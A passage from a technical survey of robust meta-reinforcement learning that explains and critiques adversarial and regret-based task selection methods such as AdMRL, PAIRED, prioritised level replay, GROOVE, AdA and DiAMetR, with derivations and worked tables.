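$$0 \approx H\,\Delta\theta + M\,\Delta\psi, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 \hat\eta_\phi}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 \hat\eta_\phi}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi^\top}.$$

Solving for $\Delta\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\psi^\top} = -H^{-1}M.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the return curves around the planned policy. $M$ describes how the slope of the return there changes with the task. For the robot with one throttle, $H = -3.125$ and $M = 2.5$, which gives the 0.8 in the table.

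The derivation assumes that each task has a unique best policy in the model. Neural network policies hardly ever meet this assumption, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The return is flat along directions in weight space that leave behaviour unchanged, so the Hessian has no inverse. The formula also requires planning to have converged, but a real planning run stops after a fixed number of updates.

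### The Hessian and the conjugate gradient step

Imagined rollouts provide the estimate of the Hessian. The return is an average over trajectories $\tau$, weighted by their probability $\pi_\theta(\tau)$, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Using this identity twice gives

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g\,g^\top + \nabla_\theta\, g\big)\,R_\psi(\tau)\Big], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau),$$

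where $R_\psi(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory. This is the REINFORCE estimator, a standard way to compute policy gradients, taken to second order. The transition probabilities drop out of $g$ because they don't depend on the policy's parameters.

A policy with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries, which takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to invert. The conjugate gradient method solves $Hx = b$ without forming $H$. It repeatedly improves a guess, and each improvement requires only the product of $H$ with a vector. Automatic differentiation computes this product in a constant multiple of the time it takes to evaluate the return. AdMRL solves one system per task parameter, with the matching column of $M$ as $b$, in 200 iterations.

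The standard method for solving $Hx = b$ requires $H$ to be positive definite, meaning that the quadratic $x^\top H x$ curves upwards in every direction. Lin and colleagues found that their $H$ never was, so they solved $H^\top H x = H^\top b$ instead. This equation has the same solution when $H$ is invertible, and the quadratic for $H^\top H$ never curves downwards. However, multiplying by $H^\top$ magnifies the difference between steep and flat directions, which slows convergence.

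### What the search costs

The task search needs almost no extra real samples because it reuses rollouts from the practice step. The early rollouts show how the planned policy behaves, and the later ones show the improved policy. The search computes the matrices $H$ and $M$ from imagined rollouts.

Planning takes far more computation than the search for the worst task. With the published settings, each task after the first uses about 8 million imagined steps for zero-shot planning and another 12 million during practice, compared with an average of 40,000 real steps. Lin and colleagues argue that computing the task gradient takes negligible time by comparison, based on operation counts rather than measured running times.

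The same imbalance appears at test time. A PEARL agent adapts by updating an input to its policy, which takes very little time, whereas an AdMRL agent trains a new policy in the model. AdMRL therefore suits a robot that can wait for its next assignment better than one whose target changes while it runs.

### Tests against MAML and PEARL

The tests used simulated robots, with these task parameters:

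| Environment | Task parameters and their ranges |
|---|---|
| Hopper2D (one leg) | Forward velocity −2 to 2, height 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | Forward velocity −2 to 2, height 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Ant2D (four legs) | Velocity −3 to 3 in each of two directions |
| Ant3D (four legs) | As Ant2D, with height 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cheetah-Highdim (two legs) | 18 numbers, each −1 to 1 |

In the velocity tasks, the robot loses reward in proportion to its distance from each target. The published formula lacks the minus sign, which Matsumoto and colleagues include in theirs. In the Cheetah tasks, the reward is a weighted sum of the 18 numbers that describe the robot's state, with the task parameters as weights. Some choices of weights reward front flips, and others reward back flips or jumps.

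MAML used 80 million real steps in meta-training, PEARL 2.5 million, and AdMRL 0.4 or 0.8 million. MAML and PEARL could visit 150 tasks, and AdMRL 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues tested the methods on velocity tasks, using a grid of 36 targets, or 48 for Ant3D, and averaged the returns over all targets and three random seeds. AdMRL had a higher average return than MAML and PEARL after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps of adaptation, and even its zero-shot policies did better than theirs. More data often added little to AdMRL's zero-shot return.

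The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of returns. The curves show average performance over tasks, although the abstract claims better worst-case performance than existing meta-reinforcement learning methods. The experiments on worst-case regret compare AdMRL only with variants of itself.

We also can't tell from these comparisons how much the adversarial tasks contributed. AdMRL learns a model, which usually reduces the real experience needed, and its agent is given the reward function, which specifies exactly what to do in each task. Either advantage could produce a large gain even if the trainer chose every task at random.

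### The effect of adversarial task choice

Lin and colleagues compared AdMRL with two variants that use the same model and known reward and differ only in how they pick training tasks. MB-Unif samples tasks uniformly, and MB-Gauss samples them from a Gaussian with a variance of 1. They trained all three on 20 tasks and mapped their regret over a 6 × 6 grid of targets after 6,000 steps of adaptation.

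Both random variants did well near the centre and worse at the edges. AdMRL had much lower regret at the edges and a lower maximum regret over the grid. A plot of its Ant3D training tasks shows that the search moved quickly to the boundary. The paper gives no average return for the two random variants, so it is unclear how choosing tasks adversarially affects average return.

MB-Unif is the fairer comparison. On the Ant2D square, a Gaussian with a variance of 1 puts only about 9% of tasks (roughly two in 20) outside the inner square from −2 to 2, while uniform sampling puts 56% there (about 11 in 20). AdMRL's advantage over MB-Unif therefore can't come just from visiting fast targets that MB-Unif never saw. It may come from visiting them more often, or from reaching the extreme corners, where uniform sampling would place only about two tasks in 20.

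Sampling targets at the edges from the start might do as well on these tasks, and it would not require a Hessian. PEARL's regret map is enough to guess that the hard targets lie there. Lin and colleagues did not test this simpler rule, so the velocity results support training on hard tasks more clearly than they support the gradient search.

The Cheetah tasks are better evidence that the search helps. Their reward is linear in $\psi$, so doubling $\psi$ doubles every reward and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A task inside the cube is therefore a scaled-down copy of one on its boundary. The test drew 20 tasks uniformly from the boundary, but uniform sampling from the cube covers the same behaviours, so sampling the boundary more often would achieve little. AdMRL still had a clearly lower worst-case regret than both random variants, which suggests that the gradient found informative combinations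 of the 18 parameters. However, the largest regret among 20 random tests is a noisy measure of the worst case in 18 dimensions.

In the out-of-distribution test, Lin and colleagues trained on Ant2D targets in the square from −3 to 3 and tested on the boundary of a square from −5 to 5. AdMRL again had lower regret than MB-Unif and MB-Gauss. Its model also predicted real movements more accurately on these targets. This supports the proposed explanation that hard tasks produce data that correct the model where it is least accurate. A model trained on fast running also needs to extrapolate less.

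This shift affects only the reward, and the agent receives the new reward function. A heavier robot or a slippery floor would break the assumption that all tasks share the same dynamics, and the search does not prepare the model for that kind of change.

### The dispute over known task parameters

NeurIPS accepted *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) despite two recommendations to reject it. According to the meta-review, the main disagreement was over the baselines. One referee argued that comparisons with MAML and PEARL are irrelevant because AdMRL receives the task parameters even at test time. The referee also argued that such strong zero-shot results cast doubt on the benchmark. If the agent hardly needs to adapt, an ordinary policy that takes the target as an input might do just as well.

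Lin and colleagues added three baselines of that kind. One was a single policy trained on all the tasks together, and the other two were MAML and PEARL with the target given to their policies. AdMRL did better than all three, with about 100 times fewer samples than the joint policy and the MAML version, and 3 times fewer than the PEARL version. The researchers suggest the baselines did worse because the best policy depends on the target in too complicated a way for a neural network to represent.

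Despite that explanation, two referees were still surprised that policies with the same information did so poorly, and one wanted to check how well Lin and colleagues had tuned them. Another expected a model-free policy with the target as input to match AdMRL eventually, but only with many more samples. The single policy had 100 times as many samples, so its poor result is probably not due to a shortage of data, though it could be due to poor tuning.

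Lin and colleagues concede that their setting differs from standard meta-reinforcement learning, but defend it as realistic because engineers often write families of reward functions by hand. They also argue that a trainer can hardly prepare for the worst task without knowing which tasks are possible. The second argument is a good reason to give the trainer the task family, but it doesn't explain why the agent should know its task at test time. Lin and colleagues suggest a version in which the agent infers the task parameters, and leave it to future work. Such an agent would have to explore to find out what it should do, and AdMRL's measure of regret doesn't account for this exploration.

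### Choosing environments by model error

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) pursues nearly the same objective without a known reward. It trains a model of the dynamics over many environments that differ in terrain or layout, aiming to minimise the largest regret over all environments and all possible reward functions. AdMRL's gradient cannot be calculated in this setting because no reward is available during training.

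Their method, WAKER, uses the model's prediction error in its place. Rigter and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the regret in any environment is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{model error},$$

where the model error is the average distance between predicted and true next-state distributions under a policy that seeks out errors. The proof assumes that the agent can find the best policy in the model. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 39,600, while no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the error is below about 0.25%. It still justifies reducing the largest error.

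WAKER trains several copies of the dynamics model and uses their disagreement to estimate the model's error. It picks a random environment for 20% of the rollouts and otherwise favours environments with high estimated error. The error estimate replaces AdMRL's Hessian and its comparison of policies before and after practice. But it directs effort towards errors that may not matter for any reward the agent will receive.

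Rigter and colleagues also tested hand-made rules for choosing training environments, which the AdMRL experiments did not include. One rule used only the most complex environment, and another used mostly complex ones. The table shows average scores over the worst 10 of 100 random environments, for five seeds.

| Task | Uniform sampling | Most complex only | Mostly complex | WAKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
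| Sorting blocks, point robot | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Sorting blocks, car robot | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Walking on rough terrain | 749 | 543 | 792 | 818 |
| Hopping on rough terrain | 279 | 223 | 346 | 342 |

The mostly complex rule came close to WAKER on terrain, where steepness is a good guide to difficulty, but fell well behind on the block tasks. Training only on the most complex environment was worse than uniform sampling in all four cases. AdMRL is less prone to this failure because its training task changes between iterations and its model keeps learning from the data of earlier tasks. WAKER's average scores were similar to or better than uniform sampling's, so in these tests it improved results on the worst environments without lowering average performance.

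## Choosing tasks by regret instead of return (PAIRED and its use in meta-learning)

AdMRL can follow the gradient of regret only because it has a differentiable formula for the reward. It therefore can't be used on a maze whose task parameters are the positions of its walls, since a square either contains a wall or doesn't. A trainer can instead have a second neural network, the adversary, propose tasks and learn by trial and error which ones are hard. If the adversary's reward is simply the negative of the agent's return, however, it is highest for impossible tasks.

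In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary of this kind to place blocks in a grid, and it built mazes with unreachable goals. They also let such an adversary apply extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Once the limit on these forces reached the robot's own strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. TR-MAML faces a hopeless task only if the designer has listed one, whereas an adversary that designs its own tasks can create any number of them.

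Dennis and colleagues' remedy, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), rewards the adversary for regret. It requires only being able to set the task parameters and run agents. They call the general problem unsupervised environment design, in which the designer supplies the parameters and an algorithm chooses their values during training.

### Two agents in the same maze

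PAIRED trains two agents, the protagonist, which is the one the trainer wants, and the antagonist. It uses the antagonist's return in place of the unknown best achievable return.

In each round, the adversary places the start, then the goal, then one block at a time. Both agents run several rollouts in the finished maze. With $m$ rollouts each, and $R^A_j$ and $R^P_j$ for the antagonist's and protagonist's returns, the estimated regret is

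$$\max_j R^A_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m R^P_j.$$

All three networks then take an ordinary reinforcement learning step. The protagonist's update lowers this number, and the updates of the antagonist and the adversary raise it. Some made-up returns show which maze the adversary would favour:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
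| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One corner to turn | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An adversary that maximises regret picks the maze with a single corner, whereas one that minimised return would pick the maze with the walled-off goal. It picks the single corner over the corridor, even though the protagonist does worse in the corridor, because the antagonist earns more when it reaches the goal sooner. Regret is therefore highest in the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist has learned to turn corners, the regret in the single-corner maze disappears and the adversary does better with the corridor. The tasks therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without the hand-made stages that Matsumoto and colleagues needed.

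Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best rollout because they found it reduces noise. Using the best rollout also overstates regret when outcomes depend on luck. If two identical agents each solve a maze half the time and success gives a return of 1, the estimated regret would average about 0.44 with four rollouts each.

In tests on two hand-designed mazes, the PAIRED protagonist reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. An agent trained against a return-minimising adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and one trained on randomly placed blocks never reached it in either maze. Each figure comes from 50 trials over five seeds. The agents had no prior practice in these mazes, so the results measure generalisation rather than adaptation. PAIRED trains two extra networks, and only one of its two agents is useful after training.

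### What the equilibrium argument needs

PAIRED's main theorem assumes that the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium, where none could increase its reward by changing alone. It also assumes that the antagonist and the adversary could not do better by changing together. The proof treats these two as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium policy then has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy.

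Without the coordination assumption, the agents can get stuck. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist can solve only mazes with one corner, and the adversary builds nothing else. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to follow corridors it never sees, and the adversary gains nothing by building them, because the antagonist would fail there too. No agent can improve alone, yet the protagonist's true regret in corridors is large. Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Neither proof shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

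They also prove that minimising the largest regret gives a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do this and that the returns for success and failure lie far enough apart. Their examples count a return of at least 75 as success:

- One policy gets 0 on both of two tasks, and another gets 100 and −1. Maximising the minimum return selects the policy that never succeeds.
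- One policy gets 75 on each of five tasks, and another gets 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Maximising the mean selects the policy that sometimes fails, because its mean is 80.

Minimising the largest regret selects the better policy in both cases. In meta-reinforcement learning, though, a policy can succeed on every solvable task only if the agent has enough rollouts to identify the task.

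### Replaying high-regret tasks

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that a trainer can often do without the adversary network. They built on prioritised level replay (PLR), where "level" means a task. PLR draws tasks at random, scores the agent's performance on each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for more practice.

Scores go out of date as the agent learns, so the replay rule also favours tasks with old scores. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying task $i$ as

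$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)},$$

where $S_i$ is the task's score, $h$ turns scores into weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The age of the score is $c - C_i$, and $\rho$ is the share of the probability that depends on age.

With no antagonist, the score has to come from the agent's own records. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates of regret, both of which rely on the agent's value function $V$, its prediction of the return still to come. Positive value loss averages the occasions on which events turned out better than $V$ predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the prediction with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever had on the task:

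$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

If the agent has never reached the goal, $R_{\max}$ is zero, and the score is close to zero once $V$ has learned to predict failure. This happens whether the maze is impossible or just hard. AdMRL's estimate has the same limitation.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed robust PLR, which trains on less data. Ordinary PLR updates the policy on both new random tasks and replayed ones, but robust PLR uses the random tasks only to compute scores. They show that if a fraction $p$ of training uses regret-maximising tasks and the rest uses random ones, the largest regret at equilibrium is within $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$ of the best possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. This gap falls to zero at $p = 1$, but at $p = 0.5$ it equals the whole range of returns, so the bound is uninformative. As with PAIRED,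 there is no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

In the maze tests, both versions of PLR did significantly better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. On a car-racing task, the PAIRED adversary gradually shifted to simple tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist eventually drove badly even on those. Robust PLR used half as many policy updates as ordinary PLR but still beat it on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, and its minimum returns tended to be higher than those of the other methods. Replay can only keep tasks that the random generator produces, and Jiang and colleagues expect random search to struggle when tasks have many more parameters.

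### GROOVE: tasks for a learned update rule

In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied replay to a form of meta-learning that learns the training algorithm itself. Learned policy gradient (LPG) replaces MAML's gradient steps with a neural network that takes an agent's experience as input and outputs the changes to its policy. Each agent starts from scratch in its task and trains for thousands of steps using the network's updates.

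Measuring regret once therefore requires a whole training run. The result also depends heavily on which agent's return is treated as the best achievable. Jackson and colleagues train a second agent on the same task with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. Their score, algorithmic regret, is the A2C agent's final return minus the final return of the agent trained with the learned rule. Their method, GROOVE, trains LPG on a mixture of random tasks and replayed tasks with high algorithmic regret.

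LPG with uniform sampling is the natural comparison because it differs only in how it chooses tasks. Both methods were trained entirely on small gridworlds.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New gridworlds, lower-scoring half of tasks | GROOVE consistently better |
| New gridworlds, higher-scoring half of tasks | About equal |
| New gridworlds below 75% of A2C's return | Nearly three times as many with uniform sampling |
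| 57 Atari games | GROOVE better on 39, worse on 17, equal on 1 |
| 4 Procgen games | GROOVE better on 2, worse on 1, equal on 1 |

The gridworld results are the most relevant to robustness. Over ten seeds, performance improved on hard tasks and did not get noticeably worse on easy ones. The advantage on Atari is impressive because the games lie far outside the training distribution, although both methods still did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

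Surprisingly, replacing A2C's return with the true optimum, which can be calculated exactly in a gridworld, made performance worse on all four of the simplified Atari games tested. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the optimum ignores training time, so it assigns high regret to tasks that no algorithm could master in the time available, whereas A2C has the same time limit as the learned rule. A2C also worked better as the antagonist than PPO, a newer algorithm, perhaps because LPG can represent A2C's update but not PPO's. However, a task on which A2C fails shows no regret, even if another algorithm could learn it.

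Meta-training took 3 hours on a single V100 graphics card, compared with 24 hours on a 16-core TPU for the original version of LPG. The speed-up comes from faster code, not from the choice of tasks. Training an A2C agent alongside the learned one adds rollouts that aren't needed with uniform sampling.

### AdA: a curriculum for an agent with memory

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) used replay on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects touch. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it adapts without changing its weights. The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, most of them probably too hard or too easy to be useful at any given moment.

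The team compared uniform sampling with two ways of selecting tasks. "No-op filtering" runs the agent and a do-nothing policy ten times each on a new task. It accepts the task only if doing nothing scores poorly, the agent does not succeed too often, the agent's scores vary, and its behaviour affects the outcome. The other method adapts robust PLR, using a buffer of 1,000 tasks, and scores each task by the average size of the error in the agent's step-by-step value predictions.

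For an agent that adapts, the team had to change replay to score only the last attempt at each task. In early attempts the agent is experimenting and doesn't yet know the rules, so its predictions are poor and a large error isn't evidence of a bad policy. Scoring the last attempt gave better performance and sample efficiency than scoring the first attempt or the average of all attempts. The team also adjusted for the number of attempts, because tasks with few attempts would otherwise have higher scores.

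Both methods clearly beat uniform sampling, both with equal training steps and with equal computation. Replay did better than filtering, especially when the agent had many attempts. However, these comparisons use a single seed and report the median score over tasks. The team reports 20th-percentile scores when it varies the size of the model, the memory and the task pool, and the improvements are particularly clear in those scores. It doesn't report them for the choice of curriculum, so we can't tell how much replay helped on the hardest tasks.

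The full single-agent training run took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, including a week to train a smaller agent that AdA first learned to imitate. AdA still could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in the task pool, so random sampling hardly ever finds them for the replay buffer to select.

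### Estimates that do not track regret

Replay protects the worst case only if its scores measure regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether they do on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 tasks, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and computed the scores for a trained agent. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to give higher priority to tasks the agent could already do. Positive value loss was so noisy that it also gave many solved tasks a high priority. The likely cause is that an agent that sees little of its surroundings predicts its own return badly. True regret worked well as a score in settings simple enough to compute it, so the problem is in the estimates.

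Earlier tests in GROOVE gave similar evidence, with positive value loss doing worse than uniform sampling on three of the four simplified Atari games. AdA's score also depends on value predictions, but it ignores whether each prediction was too high or too low, so it is a weaker stand-in for regret than the two scores Rutherford and colleagues examined. It still beat uniform sampling, which shows that a score can be useful for training without measuring regret, although the minimax-regret guarantee doesn't apply to such a score.

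Rutherford and colleagues replace regret with "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the task. The table compares learnability with true regret for tasks where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. For each task except the impossible one, the table assumes that some policy always succeeds.

| | Impossible task | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
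| True regret | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

Learnability favours tasks that the agent solves about half the time. It ignores the worst cases, which are solvable tasks that the agent always fails, and relies on progress on other tasks to help the agent start solving them. This seems to work in practice, since the method beat random sampling, PLR and a variant that mutates high-scoring tasks in four sets of environments. It also did better on the worst fraction of tasks.

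However, it needs many rollouts. With the default settings, each refresh of the task buffer runs the agent for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 random tasks, or 10 million steps in total. Rutherford and colleagues say these steps take little time on a fast simulator, and in two of the four sets they reduced the number of policy updates to match the mutation method's computing time. Running this many steps would be impractical on a slow simulator or a real robot. For an agent that adapts, each estimate of $p$ would also need several attempts per task. The formula also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, which excludes problems like Ant-Velocity.

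Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that existing regret estimates miss challenging tasks. They propose a new estimate, maximised negative advantage, and a generator that receives feedback more often while it builds an environment. They report that the combination consistently beats existing methods, especially in large environments. Because they aim for good zero-shot performance, their results don't show whether the new estimate can distinguish a bad policy from the mistakes an agent must make while exploring.

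### Regret that no agent can remove

Training can stall even when regret is measured perfectly. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary proposes only tasks where regret can't fall any further. The agent then never practises other tasks on which it could still improve.

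Suppose some tasks hide a prize behind one of two doors and allow a single attempt. An agent that knows the right door gets 1, while one that has to guess gets 0.5 on average, so no policy can bring the largest regret below 0.5. If the agent's regret in mazes is 0.3, the adversary gets a higher reward for proposing door tasks and stops proposing mazes. The agent's regret in mazes then stays at 0.3, even if more practice would reduce it to zero.

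This problem is particularly serious for agents that must first identify their task. Both meta-learning methods reduce it through their choice of score. AdA scores the last attempt, so if the agent had a second attempt at the doors, it could open the other one and its wrong first guess would not count. GROOVE compares its agent with an A2C agent that also has to learn the task from scratch.

Beukman and colleagues propose a more general solution. Their objective still bounds the largest regret, but it also requires the agent to behave sensibly on the remaining tasks, consistent with Bayesian reasoning about which task it is in. They prove that their algorithm, ReMiDi, yields such a policy if it converges. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept learning after training with an ordinary regret-maximising adversary had stalled.

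Regret may also help prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal. If the cheese in a maze almost always lies in one corner during training, an agent may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Its regret would be high on the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so a trainer who could measure regret would train it on those mazes more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that maximising the worst-case expected return leaves an agent vulnerable to this failure, and that preventing it under every distribution shift requires minimising the largest expected regret. The paper's argument concerns what a policy pursues rather than how it adapts, but an adapting agent could fail in a similar way, like the earlier robot that keeps looking for a southern goal in the north.

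## Preparing several policies for different degrees of task shift (DiAMetR, 2022)

TR-MAML guards against every mixture of its training tasks, and AdMRL searches every task vector that the designer allows. This much protection can slow down an agent that must first find out which task it is in. A robot prepared only for common goal locations finds them sooner than one prepared for goals anywhere, but it may never find goals elsewhere.

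Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) designed DiAMetR around this trade-off in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*. DiAMetR trains a separate meta-policy for each of several degrees of distribution shift. At test time, the agent tries these policies on the tasks it meets and chooses the one that performs best.

### The uncertainty set

An uncertainty set contains all task distributions within a stated distance of the training distribution. If $p$ is the training distribution, $D$ measures the distance to another distribution $q$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed, the worst-case objective over the set is

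$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \,:\, D(p\,\|\,q) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_\tau(\theta)\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary meta-training, and a larger $\epsilon$ lets the distribution concentrate on harder tasks. CVaR only reweights tasks that occur in training, whereas the distributions in Ajay and colleagues' sets can include new tasks. They average regret over all the episodes in a task, so a policy that searches slowly has higher regret.

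DiAMetR measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over tasks drawn from $p$. With 200 equally likely training tasks, $\epsilon = 0.05$ lets the probability of one task rise from 0.5% to about 7% if the other probabilities all shrink by the same factor. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, it can rise to about 35%.

### Why broader preparation slows adaptation

Ajay and colleagues analyse the trade-off in a simple search problem. A goal is hidden in one cell of a grid, and each episode ends in a cell that the agent picks at random from a fixed distribution until it finds the goal, after which it returns there every time. An agent that picks the goal cell with probability $\pi(g)$ needs $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average to find it, which the analysis uses as the regret. The best search picks each cell with probability proportional to the square root of the chance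 that the goal is there.

Suppose the grid has 100 cells, and the 10 nearest the start contain 99% of the training goals. The table shows the average number of episodes three policies need to find the goal, calculated with the paper's formulas. Each policy is the best for a different share of far goals.

| Share of far goals the policy expects | Near goal | Far goal | Average if 1% are far | Average if 25% are far | Average if 90% are far |
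|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no shift) | 13 | 388 | 17 | 107 | 351 |
| 25% | 27 | 142 | 28 | 56 | 130 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for 25% far goals doubles the search time for near ones. Not preparing is worse if the shift occurs, because the unprepared policy then takes longer on average than one that searches every cell equally. Similarly, in the paper's general bound, excess regret depends on the ratio between the shift a policy was trained for and the actual shift, and it grows whether the policy was prepared for too much shift or too little. A set of policies with closely spaced values of $\epsilon$ keeps that ratio small. If the training distribution contains no far goals, the unprepared policy never looks for them and its excess regret is infinite.

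The trade-off is this steep partly because the agent in the model doesn't remember where it has looked. An agent that tried each cell once, near ones first, would find near goals in 5.5 episodes on average and far goals in 55.5. Trying the cells in random order would take 50.5 episodes on average for either, so searching near cells first would add only about 10% to the episodes needed for far goals. Trained agents may not search this efficiently, though. Lee and Chung (2021) argue in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* that an agent trained on one set of goal cells is unlikely to explore the remaining cells efficiently after finding the familiar ones empty.

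### Training one policy for each level

DiAMetR first uses RL² to train an ordinary meta-policy on the training distribution. In RL², a recurrent network adapts to a task through its memory. This meta-policy is the one for $\epsilon = 0$, and its recorded trajectories provide the data for generating new tasks. DiAMetR then gives each larger $\epsilon$ its own meta-policy and adversarial task distribution.

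If the shift only makes rare training tasks more common, the adversarial distribution consists of one weight per training task, as in TR-MAML, with the KL limit added. For tasks outside the training range, the trainer fits a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a trajectory into a short vector $z$, and its decoder turns any $z$ into a reward function or a set of dynamics. Fitting also pushes the vectors of the training tasks towards a standard Gaussian. The adversarial distribution is then a second Gaussian with adjustable mean and spread, and some of its samples decode to tasks outside the training range. If $z$ were a single number and the mean stayed at zero, $\epsilon = 0.1$ would let the standard deviation grow from 1 to about 1.4, and $\epsilon = 0.8$ to about 3.5.

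Each iteration makes three updates:

1. The meta-policy trains on tasks from the adversarial distribution. If tasks differ in reward, it acts in the real environment and receives the decoder's reward. If they differ in dynamics, it trains inside the decoder's model.
2. The adversary moves towards tasks on which the meta-policy gets a low return, minus a penalty for distance from the training distribution.
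3. The penalty's weight rises if the distance exceeds $\epsilon$ and otherwise falls.

The second update minimises return, although the stated objective is to maximise regret. The two are equivalent only when the best achievable return is the same for every task. This adversary would therefore tend to choose decoded goals that the robot cannot reach, just as the return-minimising adversary in the PAIRED experiments tended to generate impossible mazes. The limit on distance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

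The decoder also relies on knowledge of the task family. For hidden goals, the encoder receives the average of the states where the robot earned a reward, and the decoder outputs a location with reward concentrated around it. For wind, the decoder adds a term to the predicted next state. When Ajay and colleagues used a plain autoencoder without this structure, performance on the test tasks fell. DiAMetR can generate goals farther away largely because its designers specified that tasks differ in goal location. For a task family with less obvious structure, a designer might not know what structure to build in.

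### Choosing a policy at test time

The agent chooses among its policies without measuring the shift directly. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. Each pull runs one meta-policy for a "meta-episode", which is two episodes in the same task, or one in the wind environment. The agent uses Thompson sampling, an algorithm that favours policies with high returns so far while still trying the others.

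Choosing a policy takes 250 meta-episodes, or 6,250 steps in the wind environment, 30,000 for a simple point robot and 100,000 for the Ant. The chosen policy then needs one exploratory episode in each new task with a hidden goal. For comparison, Ajay and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on individual test tasks with the point robot. It needed more than a million steps, with or without pre-training on the training tasks.

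The selection assumes that the shift is stable, since each of the 250 meta-episodes uses a new task from the same test distribution. It therefore suits a robot that moves to a new site and stays there better than one that faces a single unusual task. It also picks the policy with the highest average return on the test tasks, and that policy can perform poorly on the rarest ones. If only 1% of goals were far away in the search problem above, the bandit would settle on the first policy, which takes 388 episodes to find a far goal.

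### Tests on hidden goals and wind

Most of the test tasks give no reward until the robot, its gripper or the block it is pushing comes close to a hidden target. In the wind environment the target stays the same and the wind changes. For shifts outside the training range, the ranges were:

| Environment | What varies | Training range | Shifted test ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wheeled robot and point robot | Distance to the goal | 0 to 0.5 | Four bands, from 0.5 to 0.7 |
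| Robot in wind | Wind speed | 0 to 0.05 | Four bands, from 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Robot arm finding an object | Distance to the object | 0 to 0.1 | Five bands, from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | Distance to the target | 0 to 0.5 | Five bands, from 0.5 to 1.0 |

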